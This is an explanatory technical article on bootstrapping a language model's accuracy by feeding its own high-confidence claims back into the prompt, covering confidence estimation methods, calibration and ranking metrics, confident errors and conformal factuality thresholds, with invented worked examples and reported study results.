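# Prompting a language model with its own high-confidence claims

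## What it means to prompt a model with its own confident claims

Prompting a language model with its own confident claims is a way to get more accurate answers without retraining the model or looking anything up. A user or a small program has the model write short factual claims, gets the model's estimate of how likely each one is to be true, and puts the most likely ones before the next question in the prompt. The procedure can be repeated, with each pass's output going into the next prompt.

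In this example of a single pass, which uses an invented model and invented numbers, a program asks the model whether a slow-worm can shed its tail. A slow-worm is a legless lizard that many people mistake for a snake. Like many lizards, it can drop its tail to escape a predator, which very few snakes can do. The model first answers no. The program then has it produce five claims about slow-worms, with a probability for each, and keeps those at 0.8 or above.

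| Claim | Confidence | In fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slow-worm has no legs. | 0.97 | true | kept |
| A slow-worm is a lizard. | 0.88 | true | kept |
| A slow-worm can blink. | 0.82 | true | kept |
| A slow-worm gives birth to live young. | 0.60 | true | dropped |
| A slow-worm is a snake. | 0.35 | false | dropped |

The new prompt reads: "A slow-worm has no legs. A slow-worm is a lizard. A slow-worm can blink. Can a slow-worm shed its tail?" This time the model answers yes. The prompt gave it no new information, since the model could already produce the claim that a slow-worm is a lizard.

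The third column is only for the reader. The program uses only the confidences, which is why it also discarded a true claim. The confidences are also inconsistent, since the basic procedure does not require them to be consistent. An animal cannot be both a lizard and a snake, so those two scores should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.23.

### Why words in the prompt change the answer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Once "all" has been appended, the probability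 of "the" rises to 0.77. A model generating text is therefore continuing its own output as well as the user's words, and the method described here makes deliberate use of that.

The probability of a longer passage is a product of such steps:

P(w1, w2, …, wn | context) = P(w1 | context) × P(w2 | context, w1) × … × P(wn | context, w1, …, wn−1)

*Conditioning* on claims means generating text with those claims in the prompt, so that they affect the probability of what follows. A model also conditions on a question when it answers one. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the text, it gives "Darwin" a high one. The slow-worm example compares P(yes | question) with P(yes | three claims, question), where the bar means "given". Suppose these probabilities are 0.35 and 0.85.

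The shift comes from training. Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until the network predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, and in that text lizards appear with lost tails far more often than snakes do. The word "lizard" in the prompt therefore makes "yes" more likely. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes from the context. The weights stay the same, so the old answer returns when the three claims are removed.

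### Claims, confidence, calibration and coverage

A *claim* is one short statement that can be true or false. "A slow-worm is a legless lizard that bears live young" contains several claims, which should be separated because a model's confidence can be high for one and low for another. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, scored confidence in long answers both fact by fact and as a whole. Confidence varied widely between facts in the same answer, while the score for the whole answer tended to track its most confident fact. A filter that worked on whole answers would therefore let through many doubtful facts alongside confident ones.

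The *confidence* p(c) is the model's estimated probability that claim c is true, however one obtains it. This differs from the probability that the model assigns to any particular wording of the claim. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The three wordings express the same answer but split the probability between them, so the probability of any one wording understates how strongly the model favours Paris. A common remedy, from *Language Models Mostly Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), is to have the model propose an answer, then show it that answer and read off the probability it gives to the answer being correct.

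*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the claims that a calibrated model gives 0.9, about 90% are true, and the same holds at every other level:

P(c is true | p(c) = x) = x, for every x

A confidence threshold shows how likely the kept claims are to be true only if the model is calibrated. If the imaginary model is calibrated, the three claims it kept have a 0.03, 0.12 and 0.18 chance of being false. These add up to 0.33, so prompts of this kind contain about one false claim for every three prompts on average. If the errors are also independent, the chance that all three claims are true is 0.97 × 0.88 × 0.82, or about 0.70. About three in ten prompts would then contain something false, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. The chance that every claim is true falls as the prompt grows. For twenty claims at 0.95 each, it is only about 36%.

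Calibration isn't enough to make the method useful, either, because the scores also have to spread out, with true claims mostly above false ones. A model that gives every claim a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.8 would keep none of its claims.

How closely real models meet the condition depends on their training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated on question answering when they reply in a word or a sentence. Calibration broke down after the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into an assistant, and also when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Most people use assistants, so the claims they see reported at 0.8 confidence may be true much more or less often than 80% of the time.

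*Coverage* is the share of the relevant true claims that the output contains. In the example, three of the model's four true claims survived, but coverage is below three quarters because the model never produced some relevant true claims, such as that slow-worms eat slugs. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would remove the claim about blinking too. A stricter threshold lowers coverage but, if the scores are reliable, raises accuracy.

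### The loop in notation

Write B_t for the *claim bank* at the start of round t, that is, the stored set of claims from which the program builds its prompts. B_0 is usually empty. One *round* consists of four steps:

1. With the claims of B_t in the prompt, the model generates a set C_t of new claims.
2. The program obtains a confidence p(c) for each claim c.
3. The *filter* keeps the claims with p(c) ≥ τ, where τ (tau) is the threshold.
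4. The claims that pass form B_(t+1), and the next round starts from there.

In one line:

B_(t+1) = { c in B_t ∪ C_t : p(c) ≥ τ }

In the slow-worm example, B_0 is empty, C_0 has five members, τ is 0.8 and B_1 has three members. The user can ask the real question after any round, with the current bank in the prompt. *Bootstrapping* means using the model's output from one round in the prompt for the next.

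The notation leaves some important choices open. A program may score old claims again in every round, so that claims can be removed from the bank, or it may score each claim only once, in which case the bank can only grow. It may also show the bank to the model during scoring. The confidence is then p(c | B_t), and the claims already in the bank affect which others can be added. For example, if the bank contains "A slow-worm is a snake", the model is likely to give a higher score to "A slow-worm cannot shed its tail". Scoring each claim on its own avoids this, but then a sound claim cannot help expose a bad one.

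ConFix, by Yuan and colleagues, is the system closest to the loop described here. It sets the threshold τ separately for each answer, at the mean confidence of that answer's facts, and uses the facts above the mean to correct those below it. Under this rule at least one fact always passes, even when every fact in the answer is doubtful. A fixed threshold can leave the bank empty, which is sometimes the right outcome.

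Other published systems use parts of the loop for other purposes. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores a model's answers and feeds them back with later questions. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had a model label statements as true or false and used the labels as worked examples in the next round's prompt, a method they call bootstrapped few-shot prompting. *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) stores short instructions rather than factual claims. It collects them from problems that a model solved with confidence and uses them to guide the model through problems where it was unsure.

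### Retrieval, fine-tuning and revision

Three better-known techniques resemble this one. Retrieval also adds text to the prompt, but the text comes from outside documents and can include facts the model never learned, whereas a claim bank holds only what the model itself produced. Fine-tuning on the model's own output changes the weights, so its effects persist without the prompt. Anthropic trained a chat assistant this way, with labels generated by the assistant's base model instead of by humans. Asking a model to revise a draft doesn't change the weights, but it puts the whole draft in the prompt, including any mistakes, while the loop passes on only the claims that cleared the threshold and can use them for a different question.

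A recent survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), makes the same main distinction. It separates "model optimization", which improves a model by changing its parameters, from "inference refinement", which improves the output while the parameters stay fixed. Both revision and prompting with confident claims are forms of inference refinement, and the boundary between them is not sharp. ConFix, for example, repairs a draft, but it does so fact by fact and uses the confident facts as its reference.

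### The absence of an outside check

The method needs no labels or sources, so it is inexpensive to run and can be used where labels are hard to get, including on questions where human experts are themselves unreliable. But nothing outside the model corrects it, because the same network generates the claims and scores them. If its training text repeated a popular misconception often enough, the model may both produce the misconception and score it 0.95, and the misconception will then pass the filter. Running more rounds adds no new evidence.

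A model may not be a neutral judge of its own claims. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models a question with a proposed answer, placing the same answer, word for word, in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers elicited the confidence. That difference is enough to raise a claim's confidence from 0.65 to over 0.8, so whether a claim enters the bank can depend on where the program puts it in the prompt.

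A high score may also reflect something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a range of techniques that need no labels for the task, including bootstrapped few-shot prompting, on data designed to be difficult. One test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a political slant unrelated to its accuracy. Most of the techniques sorted the statements well by slant and badly by accuracy, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. No technique was reliable across the tests. Ordinary factual questions may seldom be this difficult, but a user without labels has no direct way to tell whether theirs are.

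Feeding such output back carries two risks. One is *error reinforcement*: a false claim in the prompt can make the model more likely to generate other false claims, or to give the same claim a higher confidence score the next time. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary chatbot conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, they report that mistakes in a model's earlier replies carry over into later ones, which they call context pollution. The other risk is that coverage shrinks from round to round, as the bank fills with safe, similar claims and the model generates more like them. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a similar narrowing, called "selection-induced diversity collapse", in models that learn repeatedly from a selection of their own outputs. Those outputs were used to update the models' weights, so it is unclear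 how much of the effect appears when outputs are only added to the prompt.

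## Estimating the probability that a claim is true

The loop needs a list of claims and a confidence p(c) for each one. A program that asks the model for short statements, as in the slow-worm example, gets the list directly. If the model has written prose instead, the program has to split it into claims before scoring them.

### Splitting a passage into claims

Usually a second prompt splits the passage into claims. The one in *FactReasoner* (2025) tells the model to list statements with one piece of information each, keep to the passage's wording and replace pronouns with names. For example, "She won it in 1911" would become "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911", which can be checked without the rest of the passage. The prompt also forbids the model to correct mistakes, because if it corrected a false sentence, the score would be for a claim that the passage never made.

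Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags. It can be split into one claim per state, or further, down to "California exists". Such trivial claims waste a little of a fact-checker's effort. They are a bigger problem in a claim bank, because they get very high confidence, pass the filter and contribute nothing to the next answer.

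Missing context is harder to spot than a missing name. Suppose a passage says that John Smith supported government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but it may not be true of his views on healthcare. In another example, a sentence calling a presidential adviser named Miller the architect of an immigration policy is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search can then confirm the claim with a page about a different Miller, who designs buildings.

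To measure how often missing context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson had GPT-4o split Microsoft Copilot's answers into claims using four methods. For each claim, they had the model write a second version with the missing context restored, then checked both versions against web search results. The verdicts differed for between 11.5% and 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. Some of these differences may be noise, since the searches could return different pages for the two versions. Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, discards a sentence when readers would be unlikely to agree on what it means. Of the claims it extracted, 99.0% followed from the source text, compared with 89.1% for the lowest-scoring alternative.

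When a claim loses its context, the model scores a different statement from the one the passage made. The loop then puts the claim into the prompt for another question, without the passage that would have explained it.

### Calibration error and ranking quality

Two numbers describe how good a set of confidence scores is. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the claims into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

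ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

n_b is the number of claims in bin b, and N is the total number of claims. A perfectly calibrated set of scores has an ECE of 0.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5, and scores that rank every true claim above every false one give 1.

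The two can come apart completely, as these invented scores for eight claims show.

| Claim | In fact | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 2 | true | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 3 | true | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 4 | true | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 5 | false | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 6 | false | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 7 | false | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 8 | false | 0.92 | 0.25 |

Estimator A scores every true claim above every false one, so its AUROC is 1. But its average confidence is 0.955 and only half the claims are true, so its ECE, with all the scores in one bin, is 0.455. A threshold of 0.8 would accept all four false claims. Estimator B has an ECE of 0, because three of the four claims it scores at 0.75 are true, and so is one of the four it scores at 0.25. Its AUROC is only 0.75, and the same threshold would reject every claim.

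A's fault is the easier one to repair. Given some claims with known answers, one can fit a curve that maps the old scores to better ones. Platt scaling, for instance, stretches and shifts the log-odds:

p′ = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a constant T. It couldn't rescue A, because it never moves a score across 0.5. As long as a is positive, neither method changes the order of the claims, so neither can improve a poor AUROC. Both also need labelled examples, which the loop was supposed to do without.

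Real measurements show the same split between calibration and ranking. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored GPT-4o's answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Their claim-level pipeline had an ECE of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.623. Temperature-scaled probabilities of whole answers were worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.096, but ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.765. A filter with a fixed threshold depends on calibration, while one that keeps the ten highest-scoring claims depends only on ranking.

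### Asking the model about its own claim

To obtain *P(True)*, the program shows the model a claim, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

p(c) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

If "True" has a probability of 0.54, "False" 0.06 and other words the remaining 0.40, then p(c) is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space can be separate tokens, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the variants before dividing. Each claim requires one extra run of the model, which is short because the program uses only the first token of the reply.

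Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so *SeSE* (2025) asks the question ten times and uses the fraction of "true" answers as the estimate. This takes ten runs and gives a coarse score. If the real probability is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, so the same claim may meet a threshold of 0.8 on one attempt and miss it on the next.

Early results for P(True) were encouraging under some conditions. In 2022, *Language Models Mostly Know What They Know* tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 0.5. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than ranking. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped on short questions, but less on code and long mathematical solutions. The models were also worse at judging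 their own answers than at judging those of smaller models, and the loop always requires a model to judge its own.

Newer measurements vary widely between models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports an ECE of 0.06 to 0.08 for Microsoft's small model Phi-2, about 0.25 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 0.32 to 0.34 for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Rewording the prompt changed these figures by at most 0.02. A threshold that suits one model may therefore be useless for another.

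*Stated confidence* is simpler still: the program asks for a number and uses the reply.

p(c) = u, where u is the number between 0 and 1 that the model writes

Asking the model to state its confidence works with any chatbot and uses a few tokens. The program can ask for the number while the model is listing the claims or afterward in a separate step. Some systems accept phrases instead of numbers, and Abbasli and colleagues place such phrases on a 14-level scale. Stated confidence was unreliable in their comparison, where models reasoned step by step and then rated their whole answers to TriviaQA questions. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.66. ECE ranged from 0.042 for Mistral-7B to 0.310 for GPT-4o, so the most capable model was not the best calibrated.

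### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that knows a fact should state it again when asked again, whereas an invented detail is likely to change. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) turns this into a score for single claims. The program keeps the original passage r_0, generates K more passages on the same topic, and averages the probability that each one entails the claim:

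p(c) = (1 / (K + 1)) × Σ_k P(r_k entails c), for k from 0 to K

A language model or a smaller *natural language inference* (NLI) model estimates the entailment probabilities. An NLI model takes two texts and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. If six of ten passages about slow-worms clearly entail the claim that slow-worms bear live young, that claim gets a probability of about 0.6.

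The weakness of this formula is that silence counts as disagreement. The other four passages may simply have been about diet. *SeSE* describes a remedy, which is to generate questions that the claim would answer and put those to the model several times. The program then groups the answers by meaning and computes their *semantic entropy*:

H = −Σ_m q_m × ln q_m

where q_m is the share of answers with meaning m. Ten answers that all mean the same give an entropy of 0, and an eight-to-two split gives 0.50. Low entropy indicates high confidence, but the number is not a probability, and a program has to convert it before comparing it with a threshold.

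Either way, sampling is expensive. The first version needs K extra passages and an entailment check for every pairing of claim and passage, while the second needs several new answers per claim. Abbasli and colleagues combine agreement with a verification score v(c) in a weighted average:

p(c) = α × agreement(c) + (1 − α) × v(c)

The best weight α on TriviaQA was 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.3 for Mistral-7B, so there was no single setting to recommend. Finding the right weight also requires labelled data.

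### Token probabilities reduced to the claim

The model computes a probability for each word as it writes a claim, so reading these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. The obvious score for the claim is their product. The product penalises long claims, so many programs use the geometric mean instead. Uncertainty about how to word the claim lowers both scores, even when the model is confident of the facts.

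*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) separates three reasons why a word can have a low probability. The model might have moved to a different topic, used a synonym, or asserted a different fact. Only the last bears on truth, so the paper's *claim-conditioned probability* (CCP) removes the effect of the other two.

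Suppose the model has written "Slow-worms hibernate in", and its main candidates for the next word are these (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Probability | Relation to "winter" |
|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.42 | the word chosen |
| burrows | 0.40 | a different topic: where, not when |
| summer | 0.12 | contradicts it |
| wintertime | 0.06 | same meaning |

The raw probability of "winter" is only 0.42, although the model strongly favours winter over summer. CCP leaves "burrows" out and adds the synonym:

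CCP(word) = P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradicting meaning))

= (0.42 + 0.06) / (0.42 + 0.06 + 0.12) = 0.80

An NLI model sorts the ten most likely alternatives into these groups by substituting each one into the claim. A claim's confidence is the product of the CCPs of its words, with function words such as "in" counting as 1. On 100 generated biographies, the extra work added 3% to 8% to the running time, not counting the time spent splitting the text into claims. But the method needs the token probabilities and a record of which words in the passage each claim came from.

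Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies written by four models, using an automatic fact-checker that consults Wikipedia to label the claims. CCP's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across the models, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the best competing method on each model. P(True) reached at most 0.61. All the methods did worse when the test included later sentences, perhaps because models tend to open with well-known facts. The study did not examine calibration, so it does not justify reading a CCP of 0.8 as an 80% chance that a claim is true.

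### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. In its simplest form it computes

p(c) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a list of activation values recorded while the model processes the claim, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. The reason for looking there is that activations may carry information about truth that does not reach the output.

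Most probes learn from labelled statements. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) introduces IRIS, which trains a probe without labelled statements. IRIS asks the model to reason about whether a statement is correct and records the activations at the last token of that reasoning. It then trains a small neural network on these activations, using the model's confidence in its own verdict as the label and a training objective that limits the effect of wrong labels. Scoring a claim takes one run of the model, which is longer than for P(True) because the model writes out its reasoning. The probe adds negligible computation.

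With Llama-3.1-8B, IRIS classified 90.4% of simple true and false statements correctly, compared with 87.5% for the best method of asking the model directly. On ChatGPT's answers to harder questions, it reached 70.6%, compared with 63.7% for the best direct method. The same probe trained on correct labels reached 76.7%, so training without labels missed some of the information in the activations. Moving a probe to a new topic lowered its accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average and by more than ten in the worst case. Srey and colleagues report only accuracy, which is little evidence of calibration. A probe that learns from a model's own confidence may also learn the model's mistakes if they are consistent enough.

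### Scores propagated over related claims

The slow-worm model gave "is a lizard" 0.88 and "is a snake" 0.35, and an estimator that looks at one claim at a time cannot notice the conflict. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, use such conflicts to correct the scores. Their method, BTProp, works in four steps:

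1. The model generates statements related to the target claim. It can split the claim into parts, give reasons for or against it, or write corrected versions. The process repeats for each new statement, to a depth of two in the experiments.
2. An NLI model determines how each new statement relates to its parent. It discards those that are logically unrelated.
3. The program obtains P(True) for the statements. It gives corrected versions a score of 1 to save time.
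4. An algorithm combines all the scores into one probability that the target is true.

The last step treats each score as noisy evidence. From labelled biographies, Hou and colleagues counted how often true and false statements receive scores in each range. A score below 0.2, for example, went to 12% of true statements and 30% of false ones. The calculation starts at the leaves of the tree and moves up. For a statement u with value z (true or false), it computes

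β(z, u) = P(score of u | z) × Π_v Σ_z′ P(v has value z′ | u has value z) × β(z′, v)

with the product running over the child statements v. This form applies to children that are independent of one another given the parent, and the parts of a split claim need a joint version. If true and false are equally likely at the outset, the final confidence is

p(c) = β(true, c) / (β(true, c) + β(false, c))

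In one published example, the target statement is a true claim about what determines a star's temperature, but the model wrongly gives it a score of 0.1. From that score alone, the estimated probability that the target is true is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.30), or 0.29. Adding a statement that follows from the target, scored 0.9, and one that contradicts it, scored 0.1, raises the estimate to 0.43, because according to the published tables this pair of scores is about 1.9 times as likely if the target is true as if it is false. A second pair with the same scores would raise it to 0.59, so the correction works only if the tree has enough branches.

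The method also relies on errors being scattered. If the model is wrong about a whole subject, the related statements will be consistent with the mistake and raise its score further.

In tests with GPT-3.5 on scientific answers, BTProp raised AUROC to 0.791, from 0.755 with P(True) alone. On biographies, a method based on repeated sampling did slightly better than BTProp, with 0.826 against 0.807. BTProp's results depended heavily on the kind of related statement used. Trees built only by splitting scored 0.679 on the scientific answers, well below P(True) alone. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since every node needs its own queries and the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. The method also needs labelled data to build its table of score frequencies.

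### Training a model to score its claims

Claim-level results remain modest. The pipeline of Abbasli and colleagues had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.62 on TriviaQA across five models, so it scored a true claim above a false one only slightly more often than chance. ECE ranged from 0.006 to 0.200. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the results may not carry over to the newer systems that have overtaken them.

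Liu and Wang (*Think Through Uncertainty*, 2026) tried to improve confidence scores through training. Their system, CURE, teaches a model to reason about a question, list its answer as separate claims and write a confidence next to each one. An outside program then checks the claims against web search results. Where a confidence doesn't match the verdict, a larger model rewrites the confidence but leaves the claim unchanged. The first model is then trained to prefer the corrected version to the original. Because the claims are identical in both versions, it can learn only about confidence from this step. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards true claims and ignores the tokens that express confidence.

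The separation turned out to be necessary. Liu and Wang first tried a single reward for both goals:

r = Σ_k [ z_k + (1 − (z_k − p_k)²) − ε ]

Here z_k is 1 if claim k is true and 0 if it is false, p_k is the stated confidence, and ε is a small penalty per claim that discourages padding. In theory, the squared term rewards calibration, but as training made more of the claims true, the model could easily score well by stating high confidence everywhere. About 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.8 would have filtered out very few claims.

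With separate stages, Llama-3.1-8B improved on FactBench, a set of open-ended questions from users. The share of true claims rose from 77.1% to 84.4%, AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667, and ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. Part of any difference in AUROC or ECE may come from the estimator, since the untrained model's scores came from token probabilities, while CURE's were stated in its output. Even at the best AUROC, a false claim scores higher than a true one about a third of the time. CURE also lacks two advantages of the original idea, because it changes the model's weights and uses outside sources in training.

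### Confident errors

False claims with high scores are the mistakes that damage a claim bank. In the table that BTProp uses, 32% of the false statements and 65% of the true ones scored 0.9 or more. At those rates, a threshold of 0.9 lets through a set that is 33% false if half of the incoming claims are true, and 11% false if 80% are true. GPT-3 wrote the statements in the table and a different model scored them, so the rates could be higher for a model judging its own claims.

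Models make some of these errors even when they can answer correctly under other prompts. *HACK* (2025) examines such errors and finds that between 9% and 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes cases where both token probability and semantic entropy indicated high certainty. Many correct answers also had low certainty, so a stricter threshold would discard correct claims while keeping some incorrect ones.

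Errors that a model repeats every time are the hardest to catch. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers from several models and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. They then measured separately how well different estimators distinguished self-consistent errors and other errors from correct answers. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions.

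| Estimator | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on labels | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy drops below chance because self-consistent errors have zero entropy by definition, while correct answers often vary a little. This makes the errors look more certain than the correct answers. As models grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to over 70 billion, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so, while errors that varied across samples declined sharply. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but sampling will expose a smaller share of those that remain.

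The best remedy Tan and colleagues found was to use a second model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Adding a probe on another model's activations raised the range in the bottom right of the table to 0.81–0.93. But this is an outside check, so the model is no longer working only from its own claims.

Popular misconceptions are a likely source of repeated errors, though Tan and colleagues, who suggest this explanation, did not test it. Abbasli and colleagues report an ECE of 0.412 for GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around misconceptions, and conclude that the model was confidently wrong. But most of that miscalibration must come from scores that were too low, because the error rate among claims, averaged as a filter admits more and more of them, was only 0.002. The earlier work on P(True) found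 that large models were well calibrated on the same questions when the prompt listed the possible answers, but a claim bank offers no such list. How often misconceptions pass a filter is still unknown.

Assistant training can make a model's probabilities far too extreme. The 2022 study of P(True) found this in assistants trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dividing the log-odds by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. This correction lowers a score of 0.98 to 0.83, so a claim with that score would pass a threshold of 0.9 before the correction but not after it. The study warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that no such adjustment could fix. In Liu and Wang's failed attempt with a single reward, reinforcement learning pushed nearly all stated confidences to the top of the scale, even though calibration was part of the reward.

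## Choosing which claims go into the prompt

Once every claim has a confidence, a threshold determines which ones to keep. Suppose a perfectly calibrated estimator scores 100 claims: 40 at 0.95, 30 at 0.8, 20 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.3. Four possible thresholds would give these results on average.

| Threshold | Claims kept | True | False | Kept claims that are true | True claims that are kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
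| none | 100 | 77 | 23 | 77% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 74 | 16 | 82% | 96% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 89% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% | 49% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removes six false claims and 24 true ones. Calibration fixes that ratio, because claims scored at 0.8 include four true ones for every false one. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how much worse it is to include a false claim than to leave out a true one. Keeping a claim pays off when p × benefit is greater than (1 − p) × harm, which puts the best threshold at

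τ = harm / (harm + benefit)

A threshold of 0.8 suits a task where a false claim does four times as much harm as a true claim does good. At 0.95 the ratio is nineteen to one.

### Twenty claims at 0.95

A prompt with 20 claims, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.95, contains 20 × 0.05 = 1 false claim on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are true is 0.95^20, the 36% mentioned earlier. The chance of exactly one false claim is 38%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. For a 90% chance that all 20 are true, each claim would need a confidence of about 0.995. At 0.95 each, the prompt could include only two claims and still have a 90% chance of containing no false ones.

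Errors are rarely independent, since a model that mistakes slow-worms for snakes will get several claims about them wrong at once. The average stays at one false claim per prompt however the errors are related, but the share of prompts with no false claims can vary widely. If all 20 claims were always true or false together, 95% of prompts would be entirely true and the rest entirely false. At the other extreme, every prompt could contain exactly one false claim.

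In an intermediate case, suppose claims scored at 0.95 are 98% accurate on nine subjects out of ten and 68% accurate on the tenth. The scores are still calibrated overall. If each prompt covers one subject, about 60% of prompts are free of errors, which is better than 36%. But a prompt on the tenth subject contains more than six false claims on average, and the scores don't show which subject that is.

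### Conformal factuality

All this arithmetic assumes calibrated scores. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from labelled examples, works with any score. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to claims in four steps:

1. The user collects n questions and has the model answer them. A program splits the answers into claims and scores each claim, and people label each one true or false. This is the *calibration set*, although the scores in it need not be calibrated.
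2. For each answer i, the program records r_i, the highest score of any false claim. Deleting everything that scores r_i or less would leave only true claims. If the answer has no false claims, r_i takes the lowest possible value.
3. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α. The program sorts the values r_i from smallest to largest and takes the one at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
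4. When the model answers a new question, the program deletes every claim that scores q or less.

Suppose there are nine labelled answers, α is 0.2, and the sorted values of r_i are 0, 0.31, 0.40, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.71, 0.84 and 0.93. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth value, 0.84. The value of r for a tenth answer is unknown, but it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than 0.84, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

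The guarantee is

P(every kept claim in the new answer is true) ≥ 1 − α

and it requires the labelled questions and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Drawing all of them independently from the same source is enough. If the values r_i are all different, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter is not much stricter than it has to be. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 labelled answers, because with fewer the method has to delete everything.

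The guaranteed 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and new questions, so the share of fully correct answers may be lower for questions about reptiles, or with a particular calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto found that with 25 labelled answers per calibration set, this share had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across sets. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that an answer is useful, since an empty answer contains no false claims.

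The method was tested on GPT-4, and the model's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections were labelled by hand. Each claim's score was the number of times it recurred in five further answers. The figures below are approximate.

| Questions | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Google searches | 78% | 93% | three quarters |
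| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | nine tenths |

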